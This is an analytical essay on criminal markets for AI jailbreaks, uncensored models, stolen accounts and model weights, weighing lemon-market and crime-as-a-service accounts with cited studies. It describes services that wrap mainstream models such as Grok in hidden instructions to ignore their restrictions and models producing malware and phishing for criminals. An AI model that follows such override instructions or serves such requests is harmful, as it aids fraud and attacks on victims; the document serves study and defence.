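# What Research on Underground Markets Predicts About Trade in Jailbreaks and Stolen Model Weights

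## What is for sale and how illegal online markets work

Illegal online markets are websites and chat channels where people trade stolen data, hacking tools, drugs and other prohibited goods under assumed names. Buyers and sellers rarely know who the other is, and no court will enforce their deals. Researchers have measured these markets for about two decades. An early study, from 2007, covered seven months of messages in one chat channel. *The Art of Cybercrime Community Research* (Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 99 studies of such communities. Over the years, these communities had moved from chat channels to forums and shop-like markets, and increasingly to phone messaging apps.

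Illegal online markets have carried advertisements for artificial intelligence since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The companies that build the strongest AI models train them to refuse certain requests, such as help with malicious software. They also charge for use, and most keep the underlying files secret. Each of these restrictions creates an opportunity to sell a way around it. How large this trade can grow, what prices buyers will accept and how it responds to policing depend on what is being sold and how the markets work.

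### The four goods

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. It is usually a piece of text, but sometimes a short procedure.

An *uncensored model* has been altered or trained to rarely refuse requests. Most start from an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the weights for download. *Weights* are the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer.

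*Resold access* is access to a company's hosted model (one that runs on the company's own servers) that someone sells without the company's permission, through stolen, shared or falsely registered accounts.

*Stolen weights* are a copy of the files that a company meant to keep to itself.

| | Cost to copy | How long it keeps its value | Can the maker revoke it? | What the buyer needs | How easily the buyer can test it |
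|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Jailbreak** | Almost nothing | Often days to a week on a hosted model; far longer on a downloaded one | Yes on a hosted model; no on a downloaded one | Access to the model it works on | In minutes, but the test hands over the text |
| **Uncensored model** | Almost nothing | Until better open-weight models appear | No, once downloaded | A powerful computer, or a seller who hosts the model | Easy to see whether it refuses; harder to see which model it is |
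| **Resold access** | Cannot be copied; several buyers can share one account | Until the account closes or reaches its limit | Yes, by closing the account | A login or key | Easy to see that it answers; hard to see which model answers |
| **Stolen weights** | Small next to the cost of training | Until open-weight models catch up | No | Many costly chips and people who can run them | Hard before delivery, since a demonstration could come from an ordinary account |

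The entries for stolen weights are inferred from what such a file is, not from recorded sales, while those for the other goods are based on evidence. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, read thousands of forum threads about AI, up to July 2026. From late 2024, forum members complained that working jailbreaks for the mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Some members turned to jailbreaks for downloaded models, which keep working because nobody updates the model. But those models were generally much weaker, ran slowly and needed expensive hardware. A buyer of jailbreaks or uncensored models therefore gives up either permanence or quality. Stolen weights from a leading company would offer both, which is the main reason to treat them separately.

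Jailbreaks, uncensored models and stolen weights are all *information goods*, valuable things that anyone can copy at almost no cost. A seller with one copy can supply a thousand customers, and each customer can then become a competing seller. It is also hard to let buyers inspect a secret text, because once they have seen all of it they no longer need to pay for it. Resold access is more like an ordinary commodity. Accounts have usage limits, so each extra person on a shared account leaves less for the rest. Hughes, Collier and Thomas found many forum members hitting those limits and looking for cheap premium accounts.

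Buyers of model access also have trouble testing what they are sold. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in a grey market adjacent to the criminal one. The study audited services that resell models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without the makers' approval, often to customers in countries where the makers do not sell. The researchers put a fixed set of questions to eight models at each of three services and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. One service appeared to supply Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, under the name of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The two genuine models score 42.93% and 44.61% on a test of hard science questions, which is too close for a casual customer to notice the difference. They score 3.33% and 14.44% on competition mathematics,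 so a buyer can detect the switch, but only by knowing which questions to ask.

Uncensored models raise the same doubt about origin. *Malla*, a 2024 study of criminal AI services, traced one application, FreedomGPT, to a model called Liberty, whose download link led to a file named "Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored". This was possible because the project had published that information, which a seller who hosts a model privately has no reason to do.

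### One deal, from advertisement to dispute

A *forum* is a discussion site where members also advertise and trade illegal goods and services. The fullest recent account of an ordinary forum deal, *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (Jeannot, Marion and colleagues, 2026), is about crypters, programs that disguise malicious software so that antivirus products fail to recognise it. The paper draws on 491 threads about crypter sales, selected from about a million posts on exploit.in, a mainly Russian-speaking forum that charged the researchers $200 to join. Like jailbreaks, crypters lose value as defenders learn to spot them, and sellers may have to renew the disguise every day or two.

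The seller first opens a thread that lists features, price and terms. Prices in the sample ranged from $5 for a single file to thousands of dollars a month. Advertisements for criminal AI services look much the same. Those in *Malla* typically gave a name, prices, a list of functions, screenshots of the model answering forbidden questions and contact details.

A moderator may then close the thread until the seller pays a security deposit. Jeannot and colleagues give two ranges for the deposit, $500 to $1,500 and $1,000 to $1,800. A seller who cheats one customer and vanishes loses the deposit.

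Next the buyer looks at the seller's record. Members of exploit.in can vote for or against one another, and the votes add up to a rating. Newcomers start without a rating, so they offer customers deals to get one. One promised a discount to the first 50 clients; another offered three free files to early customers who already had a rating of 15. On Hack Forums, an English-language site that historically charged nothing to join, buyers rely more on *vouches*, public statements by earlier customers that a seller delivered, and moderators are less visible. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) distinguishes forums where a rating can change only after a trade, or only on the word of a high-status member, from forums where anyone can vote at any time. Ratings are presumably easiest to fake where anyone can vote.

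Suppose the buyer chooses a subscription at $600 a month, a price that one seller in the sample charged. Payment goes through *escrow*, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer accepts the goods. On exploit.in, that third party is the forum's guarantor. According to Security Magazine, the buyer and seller fill in a form and contact the guarantor, the buyer sends the money, the seller hands over the goods, and the buyer tells the guarantor to release the payment. The guarantor keeps 3 to 10 per cent, or $18 to $60 in this case. Guarantors are usually optional, according to *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums part 2* by the security company Sophos, but some forums ban traders who refuse to use one when asked. Scammers have responded by impersonating guarantors.

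A crypter can pass its first test and fail two days later, after the guarantor has paid the seller. Sellers therefore offer a warranty, typically free replacement for three to seven days. A jailbreak that lasts a week could be sold on the same terms.

If the seller will not honour the terms, the buyer can take the dispute to a section of the forum that *Online criminals have created their pseudo court system on the dark web* (Vanian, 2021) called an underground court. SecurityWeek reported that any member can file a complaint there, naming the defendant and attaching chat logs, payment records and screenshots. Other members may comment, but the administrators decide the case. A losing defendant has a set time to make amends or face a ban. Successful claimants can draw their money from the defendant's deposit, according to Dark Reading's *The Dark Web Has Its Own People's Court*.

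These courts can order a refund, but they cannot make a buyer forget a jailbreak or delete a file, so a buyer who complains dishonestly can end up with both the product and the money. Forums also choose which trades to protect. By the time of the Dark Reading article, most of them had banned ransomware business, including disputes over it. Administrators could also refuse to hear disputes over stolen weights if they feared the attention that trade would bring.

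### Darknet markets and Telegram channels

A *darknet market* works more like an online shop. It runs on an anonymity network such as Tor and sorts its listings by category. Each listing shows a price, a description, the seller's rating and reviews from earlier buyers. Buyers pay in cryptocurrency. There is much less conversation than on a forum, so buyers have less chance to question a seller in front of experts. Escrow also concentrates the risk, because the operators hold the money from many sales at once. Hughes and colleagues note in their survey that some operators have closed their site and kept the money, which traders call an exit scam.

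Telegram, a messaging app, has even less structure. A channel has no departments or separate threads, and a seller who runs one decides which complaints stay visible. But sales are fast. Some of the crypter sellers whom Jeannot and colleagues studied deal entirely through an automated Telegram account that takes payment and returns the product almost at once, with little or no human support. One charged $5 a file, or $109 a month for unlimited use. Few buyers will bother with a guarantor for a $5 purchase. This kind of sale suits jailbreaks and shared accounts, but it is hard to imagine anyone buying a leading company's weights that way.

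The venues overlap in practice. A seller may advertise on a forum, where a rating counts for something, and deliver through Telegram.

### How researchers know what they know

Most of the evidence comes from *scraping*, in which a program visits a site and saves what an ordinary member could read. More than half of the 99 studies in the 2024 survey by Hughes and colleagues collected their own data this way. Others draw on shared archives such as the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's CrimeBB, which then held over 100 million posts from 34 forums. Scrapers miss private messages, invitation-only forums and anything moderators deleted before the scrape.

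Scraped pages also record advertisements, not sales. Buyers haggle, so the advertised price may exceed the real one. Sellers who run out of stock may set an absurdly high price to keep a listing up, and researchers who include that price in an average will count it as trade. On darknet markets, researchers usually treat each review as one sale, although sellers can review themselves from second accounts and many real buyers leave no review. *Measurement by Proxy* (Cuevas, Miedema and colleagues, 2022) compared scraped pages from Hansa Market with the site's own database, which police had seized. According to the survey, it found that scraping gives a lower bound on activity. Few studies have similar data to check against, and about three quarters of those in the survey used no outside source to verify their results.

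Leaked databases let researchers see the private side of forums. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) uses one from nulled.io that covers January 2015 to May 2016 and contains 3.5 million posts by nearly 300,000 users. A language model sorted each thread's opening post by how openly it revealed crime, and its labels matched human labels on 83% of a 100-post test set. About 26% of opening posts were plainly criminal, 41% ambiguous and 30% harmless. Among users who had started a thread, about 11% of the total, 37.5% disclosed a crime at least once. That is roughly 4% of all users, but the true share is probably higher because the team did not label comments or private messages.

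More important for the study of markets, they found that the number of ambiguous posts a user had written predicted private messaging more strongly than the number of openly criminal ones. Much of the real business may therefore begin with a vague public post and continue in private messages, which scrapers cannot collect. Leaks have limits too, because each is a snapshot that soon goes out of date, and traders who learn of a leak may change their habits or leave.

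A test purchase can show whether a seller delivers, which posts and databases cannot. For *Hack for Hire*, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues posed as customers and asked 27 services that offered to break into email accounts to attack accounts the researchers controlled. According to Techzine's *Many hacker-for-hire services are scammers or inefficient*, 10 never replied, 12 replied but attempted nothing, and 5 launched an attack. Counting advertisements would have put the number of working services at 27. But test purchases are slow, cover few sellers and suit cheap goods, and a university is unlikely to approve buying stolen weights.

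Court files and arrest reports provide a confirmed link between a screen name and a crime, which the other sources lack. Researchers have used them to check which forum members the police took seriously. These records cover only people the police caught, who may well have been more careless than the rest.

Research on these markets is skewed in several ways. English-language forums figure in 96% of the surveyed studies, though some of the most organised trading happens in Russian. Public forums also over-represent beginners, because skilled people with good security habits have less need to ask questions in the open. Hughes, Collier and Thomas acknowledge that limit in their own data. They are also wary of case studies from security companies, which have a commercial reason to present a small experiment as a major threat. Several of the accounts of escrow and forum courts above come from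 such companies, so the same caution applies to them. However, a description of how a guarantor works leaves less room for exaggeration than a claim about how dangerous a new product is, and so deserves more trust.

Sellers also exaggerate, so an absence of forum discussion is informative. Hughes, Collier and Thomas argue that if AI tools had transformed hacking, guides and add-ons for them would have appeared on the forums, as they did for earlier tools. This argument is strong for jailbreaks and resold accounts, because their sellers need a stream of customers and have to advertise somewhere. It is much weaker for stolen weights, because one buyer may be enough and neither party would have any reason to post about the sale.

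## The case for a small market full of fraud

Forum members may say little about success with criminal AI tools because most of the tools on sale are bad. On this view, the open trade in jailbreaks and uncensored models stays small because cheats drive away anyone with something good to sell. *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (Herley and Florêncio, 2009) made the same argument about the chat channels where thieves then sold stolen card numbers.

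### Why cheats drive out good sellers

Herley and Florêncio, two researchers at Microsoft, began with prices that seemed far too low. The security company Symantec had found sellers asking between $0.50 and $12 for a card number, even when the card had several thousand dollars available. In one recorded exchange, traders valued 40,000 financial accounts, with a face value of $10 million, at less than $500. A thief able to empty those accounts would have no reason to sell them at that price, and any other thief should have been able to find a partner willing to empty them for less than a 99% cut. The prices were probably low because most of the goods were worth very little.

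One reason was *rippers*, forum slang for traders who take payment and deliver nothing, or something worthless. Herley and Florêncio compared their effect to a tax on every trade, because rippers always take a share of what buyers spend out of the market. Their rough calculation used a survey of victims, in which a stolen card led to about $350 of fraud. If banks stop 90% of attempts, a genuine card number is worth $35 to a buyer. A buyer who pays $3.50 per number and wants to double the money needs $7 back on average, and gets it if one number in five is genuine. The tax is then 80%. Of the $3,500 spent in 1,000 sales, rippers take $2,800 and honest sellers take $700.

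That figure depends heavily on what share of attempts the banks are assumed to stop. If they stopped 95%, the same calculation would give a tax of 60%, and if they stopped 98%, the tax would be zero. Herley and Florêncio could not measure the tax directly, because none of the studies they drew on had observed a completed sale. Their evidence of cheating was indirect but fairly strong. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers posted failed an arithmetic check that every valid number passes. The channel's commands for checking a card's validity and credit limit did not work as advertised, and the researchers who tested them suspected that the administrator used them to steal the numbers.

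George Akerlof described the general problem in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example. In what economists call a *lemon market*, buyers cannot tell good from bad, so prices fall and honest sellers leave. Suppose the quality of goods ranges evenly from 0 to 1. Each seller will accept any price above the item's quality, and each buyer would pay up to one and a half times its quality. If buyers could see the quality, every item would sell. If they cannot, then at a price of p, sellers offer only items with a quality below p, which have an average quality of p/2. An average item is then worth 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price, so nothing sells at any price.

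The same reasoning applies to a jailbreak. Suppose a working one is worth $100 to a buyer and 60% of sellers cheat. The buyer has a 40% chance of getting a working jailbreak, and so will offer at most $40. An honest seller who can earn $50 by using the jailbreak privately will not sell. If half of the honest sellers are in that position, 20 out of every 100 sellers leave. Only 20 of the remaining 80 are honest, so the most a buyer will offer falls to $25. That price drives out any remaining honest sellers who could earn $30 from private use, and offers fall again.

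If a fraction q of sellers cheat and the good is worth v to the buyer, the buyer will offer at most v(1 − q). More capable AI models do not fix this market by themselves. A jailbreak for a better model might be worth $1,000 to the buyer, which would raise the offer to $400 if 60% of sellers cheat, but it would also be worth more to its owner. Owners who can earn more than 40% of the buyer's value by using the jailbreak themselves will still keep it.

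A stolen card number loses its value once somebody drains the account, so its holder must choose between using it and selling it. The owner of a jailbreak can do both, and can sell the same text ten times at $40 for a total of $400. But each new user may lead the developer to notice and block the method sooner, and that risk discourages selling. The argument for a small market full of fraud is therefore strongest for jailbreaks of hosted models. It is weaker for uncensored models, which keep working no matter how many people have a copy.

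Traders can avoid the tax by returning to partners who delivered before. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected two tiers. Organised groups would trade among themselves and take most of the profit, while the open channels would be left to newcomers, people looking for partners, people selling things they could not use, and rippers. Goods on open sale would be easy to obtain but hard to turn into money. A genuine jailbreak can fit that description, since someone who can get round a model's refusals may not know how to run a fraud. But a jailbreak on sale for a few dollars is unlikely to be a reliable source of income.

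Herley and Florêncio also warned against treating advertisements as trade. Symantec had added up the asking prices of all the card numbers it saw and reached $163 million, then estimated their potential worth at $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio thought $82 million was already a high estimate of the total fraud. Asking prices for AI products deserve the same caution. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* reports that Xanthorox, a chatbot for criminals, costs $300 a month or $2,500 a year, but those are the prices its developer hopes to get. The developer also promises that nobody outside can see what customers type. Trend Micro found no way to verify that, and a customer can use the product for a year without learning whether it is true.

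### What forum members say about "Dark AI"

Hughes, Collier and Thomas have the broadest evidence on whether AI products follow this pattern. For the first version of their study, from March 2026, they searched the Cambridge archive CrimeBB for terms such as "LLM", "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt". They kept the full thread wherever a term appeared and dropped threads that began before November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. That left 97,895 threads, the last from December 2025.

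They selected 3,203 of these to read closely, in three ways:

- 300 threads at random, spread across forums and dates
- 300 threads drawn from groups that a program had formed by sorting the collection into topics
- 2,603 threads that a language model had labelled as being about coding or hacking with AI

Two researchers read the selected threads and noted recurring themes. One of them also went through more than 20,000 further discussions and spent about five hours browsing saved copies of the forums.

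The language model selected four fifths of the material for close reading, but about two in ten of its selections had nothing to do with AI coding, and its finer labels were almost always wrong. Hughes, Collier and Thomas concluded that this sample alone would have given a badly misleading picture, because it favoured long discussions of coding over the more common uses of AI. The two smaller samples corrected for that. None of the three samples targeted sales of jailbreaks or uncensored models, so the study shows more about what members discuss than about how much they spend.

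It uses the name "Dark AI" for chatbots that sellers advertise as unrestricted, often claiming to have retrained them on hacking material. Until late 2024, developers announced new ones on most of the major forums. One advertisement from early 2023 promised help with every kind of crime, complete anonymity, unlimited text and a choice of models.

Very few threads discussed whether these products were useful. Most members who posted about them were asking for free access or speculating about the future of hacking. Others reported that the code did not work unless an expert guided the model and corrected the results. Some users were excited that a chatbot would talk about crime at all, but the conversations they pasted into the forum were mostly general. Hughes, Collier and Thomas found no significant evidence of anyone describing success with Dark AI in learning to hack or building a working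 tool.

The requests for free access are consistent with a lemon market, in which people are curious about a product but will not risk money on it. Teenagers with no money would also make such requests, and forum posts are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Interest was modest by other measures too. The number of threads mentioning WormGPT, the best-known brand, never reached 25 at any one time. None of the 11 AI topics the sorting program identified passed 100 threads a month. These topic counts are too low, because the program failed to assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads from six forum sections devoted to AI, but even doubled, they would be small for such a large archive.

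In the second quarter of 2024, people claiming to be the developers of a much-publicised criminal chatbot complained about their press coverage and agreed with the sceptics on the forums. Their product, they wrote, was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said it ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model, and that a well-known jailbreak of ChatGPT would do as well or better. Hughes, Collier and Thomas do not name the product, which left the market after a short time. They could not confirm that the posters were its developers, though sellers rarely have a reason to understate what they sell.

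Discussion of Dark AI declined from early 2024, and members turned to jailbreaking the mainstream chatbots. Many found the Chinese model DeepSeek less strict than its American rivals, but from late 2024 jailbreaks rarely lasted more than a week. A short life lowers the price, just as cheating does. If the jailbreak in the example was worth $100 for a month of use but stops working after a week, it is worth about $25. With 60% of sellers cheating, the buyer should offer no more than $10.

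Hughes, Collier and Thomas take this as evidence that refusal training works even when people can get round it, because the repeated effort keeps criminals from building a business on a jailbreak. They suggest tracking prices to measure how well the training works. Their example is a seller who offered in 2023 to make fake nude images of real women, at $1 for one picture or $75 for 90. People would not pay for this service if any chatbot made the pictures on request. The service also avoids much of the lemon problem, since customers buy a finished picture they can judge at once and lose only a dollar if they are cheated.

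Herley and Florêncio thought newcomers stayed in a bad market because they did not know better. The forum study suggests another motive, comparing Dark AI to other purchases that let beginners feel like hackers, such as trivial criminal services and hacking guides. Some customers may care little whether the chatbot can write a virus, so poor products could keep selling for years without anyone being deceived about their usefulness.

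### What buyers received

A leak from one service gives a rare direct count of paying customers. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg examined the service's source code for a study published in December 2026. SecurityLab's *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* (2026) reported that more than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had bought access. The product was an ordinary open-weight model from the French company Mistral, with standing instructions to play an AI without restrictions. It composed its answers from public articles on cybersecurity. The service had also advertised automatic scanning of networks for openings and a generator of viruses that change their own form, but neither existed.

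Services of this kind cost between $60 and $700, so 200 customers who each paid once would have brought in between $12,000 and $140,000, enough to support one or two people but not a large industry. The proportion of paying users, about 5%, is weaker evidence than it seems, because legitimate services with free registration also have many members who never pay. One leak also cannot represent the whole market. The company has a commercial interest in cyber threats, but this finding makes a threat look smaller. The company said in *ИИ в кибербезе*, its summary of the study, that it had treated the claims of security vendors and darknet sellers with equal scepticism.

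FraudGPT appears to have been a simpler fraud. Its website listed more than two dozen functions, from writing undetectable malware to checking stolen cards. Talos, Cisco's security research group, asked the developer for access over Telegram. After long negotiations, the developer gave Talos a username and password that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency to buy a program that would break through the site's own login page. Talos concluded that there was no working product. Several other would-be customers said the same person had cheated them.

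WormGPT's creator shut it down in August 2023 after heavy press coverage, but other sellers have used the name ever since, according to the security company Rapid7 (2026). Their products share no code with the original, and many simply pass requests to a commercial model. The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025* (2025) described two that the security company Cato Networks had traced to their underlying models. One ran on xAI's chatbot, Grok, with hidden instructions to ignore its restrictions. The other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

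In a legal market, a brand helps buyers because its owner can sue imitators and has a reputation to lose. Nobody can stop a stranger from selling a chatbot called WormGPT, so buyers can infer almost nothing about quality from the name. The name still attracts customers, and press coverage of WormGPT may have helped its imitators more than its creator. Herley and Florêncio noticed a similar effect in 2009. Exaggerated reports of criminal riches drew newcomers into markets where rippers were waiting to cheat them.

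The pattern continued into 2026. Kriminal, a subscription chatbot that promises "no filters, no guardrails", had no model of its own, according to SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026). The security company ThreatDown examined the service and found a list of mainstream model suppliers in the code of its public website, each with a link to the page where the operators topped up their credit. Kriminal forwarded customers' questions to those suppliers, adding text to get past their refusals.

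These cases differ in how much the buyer loses. FraudGPT's customers paid for nothing. Customers of the leaked service got a chatbot without the functions that set it apart from a free one. Someone who subscribes to Kriminal or a Grok-based WormGPT may get exactly what they wanted, a capable model that answers forbidden questions, and be wrong only about who made it. The lemon calculation counts every dishonest sale as a total loss. If many of these products are usable but overpriced, buyers will rationally pay more than the calculation implies, and the market can be larger with the same share of dishonest sales.

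### Objections

Herley and Florêncio wrote about chat channels that had almost no defence against cheating. A trader exposed as a ripper could return under a new nickname, and buyers could not get a refund. Forums with deposits, ratings and escrow are harder to cheat on, so Herley and Florêncio's cheating rates from 2009 should not be applied to a modern forum without evidence.

The open forums in the 2026 study also over-represent beginners. Check Point Research (2026) found that in early 2026 forum members mostly typed loose requests into chatbots, while more capable attackers directed AI agents with structured written plans. Hughes, Collier and Thomas reply that the open forums are still among the larger active markets, and that a real breakthrough elsewhere would have spread to them.

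That reply does not cover a method that a small group keeps to itself, and the two-tier theory predicts that the owners of the best goods will keep them private. Herley and Florêncio thought the upper tier was largely invisible and probably responsible for most of the losses. Their theory therefore supports the claim that the open market is small and dishonest, but not the same claim about the private one.

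Another weakness is that the threads in the March version end in December 2025. That version reports only that there was no evidence of major disruption up to then, and it acknowledges that an innovation in 2026 could change the picture. A later version follows the forums to July 2026, which narrows the gap. The Kriminal and Mistral findings are more recent still, and both show sellers repackaging other companies' models. But the models available to repackage have improved. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months, so a seller who swapped an old Mistral model for a newer one could offer a much better product with no extra skill. The product would then be less of a fraud, but customers could also find the same model themselves more easily.

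The hardest objection to answer is that successful users may keep quiet. Hughes, Collier and Thomas accept that these users have little incentive to post, and they quote a forum member who said in 2023 that the few people who succeed would never want attention. They reply that AI is a fashionable subject, that sellers would gladly use real results in their marketing, and that anyone with a repeatable method would win status by showing it. Forum members in their data also discussed AI at length and shared their methods where it did help, as in mass-producing websites for advertising income or running romance scams.

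People may also stop discussing a tool because it has become ordinary. Hughes, Collier and Thomas interpret the gradual decline in threads about automated article writing this way, arguing that people stopped discussing the methods once they worked. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the darknet forum Dread, found that posts about AI attracted no extra attention in the section where members discussed it most, and interprets this as a sign that AI had become routine there. A decline in talk about Dark AI could in principle have the same explanation. Unlike the article writers, however, users of Dark AI never reported successes before they went quiet.

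Private records are better evidence of how criminals use AI than forum posts. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (August 2026) described files that hackers had accidentally left exposed online, including their past requests to coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Cisco Talos studied the files and found people of all skill levels using AI to write malware and look for security flaws, so the forums understate how much criminals use AI. But most of the models in these records were closed, mainstream models rather than products made for criminals, and some of the hackers appeared to reach them through compromised company accounts.

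## The case for AI crime sold as a service

Hackers who want to use a mainstream AI model through another company's account can steal the login themselves or pay somebody who already has one. A second view is that hackers will increasingly pay. The seller keeps the jailbreak, model or stolen account, and customers pay to use it for a month or for a set number of requests. If most of the money goes to these rentals, the poor quality of branded criminal chatbots is weak evidence of how large the trade can become.

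### From selling tools to renting them

Security researchers call this arrangement *cybercrime-as-a-service*. In the 2000s, someone who bought malicious software usually received the program itself and had to install it, hide it from antivirus products and find victims. Sellers had a problem too, because customers could copy the program. Zeus, a kit for stealing bank passwords, sold for thousands of dollars until its source code leaked in 2011 and anyone could use it for free.

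Sellers later kept more of the product and the work to themselves. In ransomware-as-a-service, a developer maintains the software that locks victims' files and often runs the site where victims pay. Partners called affiliates break into companies and share each ransom with the developer, so neither side needs the other's technical skills.

The crypters sold on exploit.in, which disguise malware, are well suited to rental because each disguise soon fails, and customers would rather pay for a steady supply of new ones than own one. Jailbreaks of hosted models are well suited to rental for the same reason, and they are even easier to copy.

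### What an expiring jailbreak is worth

Suppose a jailbreak is worth $5 a day to a customer, and each night the developer has a 20% chance of blocking it. It works on the first day, has an 80% chance of working on the second and a 64% chance on the third. Its expected total value is $5 + $4 + $3.20 and so on, or $25. In general, a jailbreak worth v dollars a day has an expected total value of v/p, where p is the chance that the developer blocks it each night. If p rises to 50% in this example, the total falls to $10.

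A seller who hands over the text can therefore charge at most $25, and may not make many sales before copies spread or the developer notices.

A seller who rents access keeps the text of the jailbreak private. Customers type their questions into the seller's website, which adds the jailbreak and forwards everything to the model. When the developer blocks one jailbreak, the seller switches to another, so a customer gets 30 days of working access a month, worth $150. Renting does not make the jailbreaks themselves more valuable, because a customer who bought a replacement after every block, or about six a month, would get the same use for the same $150. The seller benefits because one jailbreak can serve many customers without any of them getting a copy. Customers also avoid having to trust a new product, and perhaps a new seller, every five days.

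Renting also brings a running cost, because the seller must replace jailbreaks that stop working. If each new jailbreak takes $200 worth of work, a seller who needs one every five days spends $40 a day, which eight customers cover at $5 a day each. The break-even number of customers is pc/v, where p is the chance that a jailbreak fails on a given day, c is the cost of a new one, and v is what each customer pays per day. If the developer improves its defences so that p rises to 50% and c to $2,000, the seller needs 200 customers. Stronger defences should therefore leave fewer and larger services, until no seller can find enough customers. Larger services are also easier for the developer to spot.

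People rent uncensored models, which do not expire in this way, mainly because they lack the hardware or the skill to run one.

### The first measurement

*Malla* was the first systematic study of AI crime services, using data from 2023. Its best-known figure is 212 services, but only 14 were for sale. The other 198 were public chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, legal websites where people can publish chatbots that run on someone else's model. The team asked these chatbots for malicious code, scam websites and phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. It tried each request three times and counted a chatbot if at least one answer was usable.

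The team found the 14 commercial services by searching nine forums and darknet markets for 145 terms related to language models. The search returned 13,353 listings, and 25 of them, posted by 11 sellers, advertised a criminal AI service. The earliest of these dated from April 2023, and the number of listings rose from two to 12 during July and August.

Across all 212, the study identified eight underlying models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. It also collected 182 jailbreaks, 179 of them from the public chatbots. Many were openly visible, but the team reconstructed 52 that their creators had hidden. A seller who rents out a jailbreak therefore cannot count on keeping its text secret.

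The commercial services charged in several ways:

| How the seller charged | Services | Asking price | Services the team obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the month | 8 | About $65 to $199 | 3 |
| By the message | 2 | $0.78 for 50 messages; $10 for 100 | 2 |
| Once | 4 | $10; $150; two at ten units of a forum's own currency | 4 |

Most sellers were already renting out their products, as one would expect when jailbreaks expire. CodeGPT and MakerGPT, which both relied on jailbreaks and were sold for a single payment, were among the cheapest products. XXXGPT also relied on a jailbreak, but rented for $90 a month.

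Renting did not protect customers from fraud, however. The team paid for monthly rentals of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and received nothing. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious of the researchers' questions and refused to deal with them. The team did receive every service sold by the message or for a single payment. Fourteen services are too few to support firm conclusions, but a first month's fee of $100 is enough to motivate fraud, and a promise of updates is no use to a customer who never gets a login.

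WormGPT's income is partly visible because it had its own cryptocurrency addresses. Two of them received 84 payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023, or about $16,000 a month. The payments are hard to match with the advertised price of €109 a month, since the 27 in Bitcoin averaged $992 and the 57 in Ethereum averaged $27, although the researchers report checking that the amounts fitted the seller's prices. Buyers also complained of paying for WormGPT and receiving nothing, so the income better reflects what people would pay for the promise of such a service than for the service itself.

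The products that arrived were better than forum complaints suggest. The team sent each of nine services 31 malicious requests, three times each. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT did well at writing code that compiled and that VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products, did not flag. This is a weak test of malicious code, since a program can compile and pass a scanner without doing what an attacker wants. WolfGPT wrote readable phishing emails that could get past a spam filter. Only EscapeGPT stood out for making working phishing sites that went undetected.

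The study also compared prices with those of conventional malware. The most expensive AI service cost $199 a month, while one ready-made computer worm sold for $399. The lower price buys less, because the customer of an AI service still has to turn its answers into a working attack.

### What has changed since 2023

Part of this market collapsed within months. By March 2024, only four of the nine services that the team had obtained still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the old models they ran on, and two because their websites closed. Counting advertisements would not have revealed the collapse, since 24 of the 25 were still up. OpenAI retired the models for everyone, so those three failures also show that a service renting out another company's model can lose its product without anyone acting against it.

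ReliaQuest, a security company, found that criminals have since been putting less time and money into dedicated criminal models and more into manipulating mainstream ones or switching to uncensored open-weight models. The market it describes includes jailbreaks, discounted accounts and subscriptions to "dark" chatbots. It also includes specialists who build deepfake software or AI call centres for other criminals, which is closer to the older service trade than anything in *Malla* is.

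Google concluded that the underground market for illicit AI tools matured in 2025, with several products that supported more than one stage of an attack. The forum study by Hughes, Collier and Thomas found declining interest in Dark AI. Google was describing what sellers offered, while the forum study was describing what members discussed and whether they reported success. Both findings can be true, because sellers can improve their range of tools while most forum members ignore it.

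The subscription chatbot Kriminal fits the service model well because it combines a jailbreak with access to mainstream models, and customers don't have to maintain either. A stolen account alone offers less, because the model still refuses the requests it would refuse from any other user.

### Stolen and shared accounts

By 2026, the busiest part of the trade appears to be ordinary access to mainstream models. Some sellers offer subscription logins, while others offer an *API key*, a string of characters that lets a program use a hosted model at the key owner's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) calls the theft of such access "LLMJacking", after cryptojacking, in which criminals use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

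The trade already has a division of labour. Some groups break into companies, while others run what Google calls LLM Mixers, services that collect stolen access and resell it to subscribers. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one of these, Jet Night, offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google believes Jet Night can make a profit at $60 only by using stolen keys, and it identified someone who was supplying the service with them. The price gap alone would not prove this, since a reseller could also split one subscription among several customers, pool free credits or quietly supply a cheaper model.

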